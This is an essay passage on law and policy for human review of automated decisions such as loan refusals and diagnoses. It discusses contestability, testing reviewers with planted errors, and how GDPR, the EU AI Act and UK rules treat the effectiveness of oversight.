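*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several purposes for involving a human besides catching errors, including giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person affected and making someone accountable. On this view, Green's evidence about accuracy does not settle whether the law should require a human.

The strongest argument for requiring a human in the decision is that it allows people to contest the result. If Rosa knows who is responsible for refusing her application, she can explain to them that her sales are seasonal. That helps her even if the bank's reviewers are no more accurate than the model across all applications. It may also improve the decision, because Rosa can provide information that the model lacked or misread. A reviewer who only rechecks the same data doesn't have that advantage.

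People can contest a decision only if they know that something has gone wrong. Rosa knows she has been refused, but a patient whose tumour the AI and the doctor both missed has no reason to complain until she becomes ill, and a borrower who receives a loan he can't afford may be happy to get it. Many people who have grounds to object will lack the time or confidence. A right to contest therefore suits wrongful refusals much better than missed diagnoses, which routine checks mostly have to catch.

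The named person also needs the power to change the result. If the bank's reviewers considered 500 complaints and reversed no refusals, either the system made no mistakes in those cases or the reviewers were not really reconsidering them. The bank could check by having independent lenders assess a sample of the complaints.

### Showing that reviewers catch errors

An institution can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some among their ordinary cases, as researchers did with physicians. Suppose a bank adds 50 faulty recommendations to its loan officers' work over several months, with safeguards so that no real applicant is harmed, and the officers catch 35. They caught 70% of the planted errors, and their true catch rate is probably between 56% and 81%.

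The bank must also count the sound recommendations that officers wrongly overturn. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right. Officers catch 30 of the 50 errors but also overturn 38 of the 950 sound recommendations. The number of right decisions falls from 950 to 942, even though the officers catch most of the errors. The officers could still be worth having if the errors they catch do much more harm than the ones they introduce.

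| Rule | What it asks of people | Must the institution show that reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision, or human intervention on request | It must be able to show that it complied, but the article sets no measure of errors caught |
| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement, or human intervention on request | The Act sets no measure |
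| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Ability to understand, override and stop the system, with training and support | Oversight must be effective, but there is no minimum catch rate |
| UK senior managers' regime | Reasonable steps to prevent breaches | Not expressly, though test results could help a manager's defence |
| FCA examples | Real challenge instead of box-ticking | No, because they create no new requirements |
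| Green's proposal | Whatever form of oversight the evidence supports | Yes, before using the system |

Among the binding rules, the AI Act comes closest to Green's standard, because a supervisor could reasonably ask a provider or hospital how it knows that its oversight is effective. But if supervisors accept training certificates and a working override button as an answer once the duties apply, an institution could comply without ever measuring how well its reviewers perform. The UK regime is vaguer about oversight but gives a particular person a reason to measure it. A head of lending who had tested the loan officers, found that they missed most planted errors and changed the process would have a much better claim to have taken reasonable steps than one who had only required the officers' approval.
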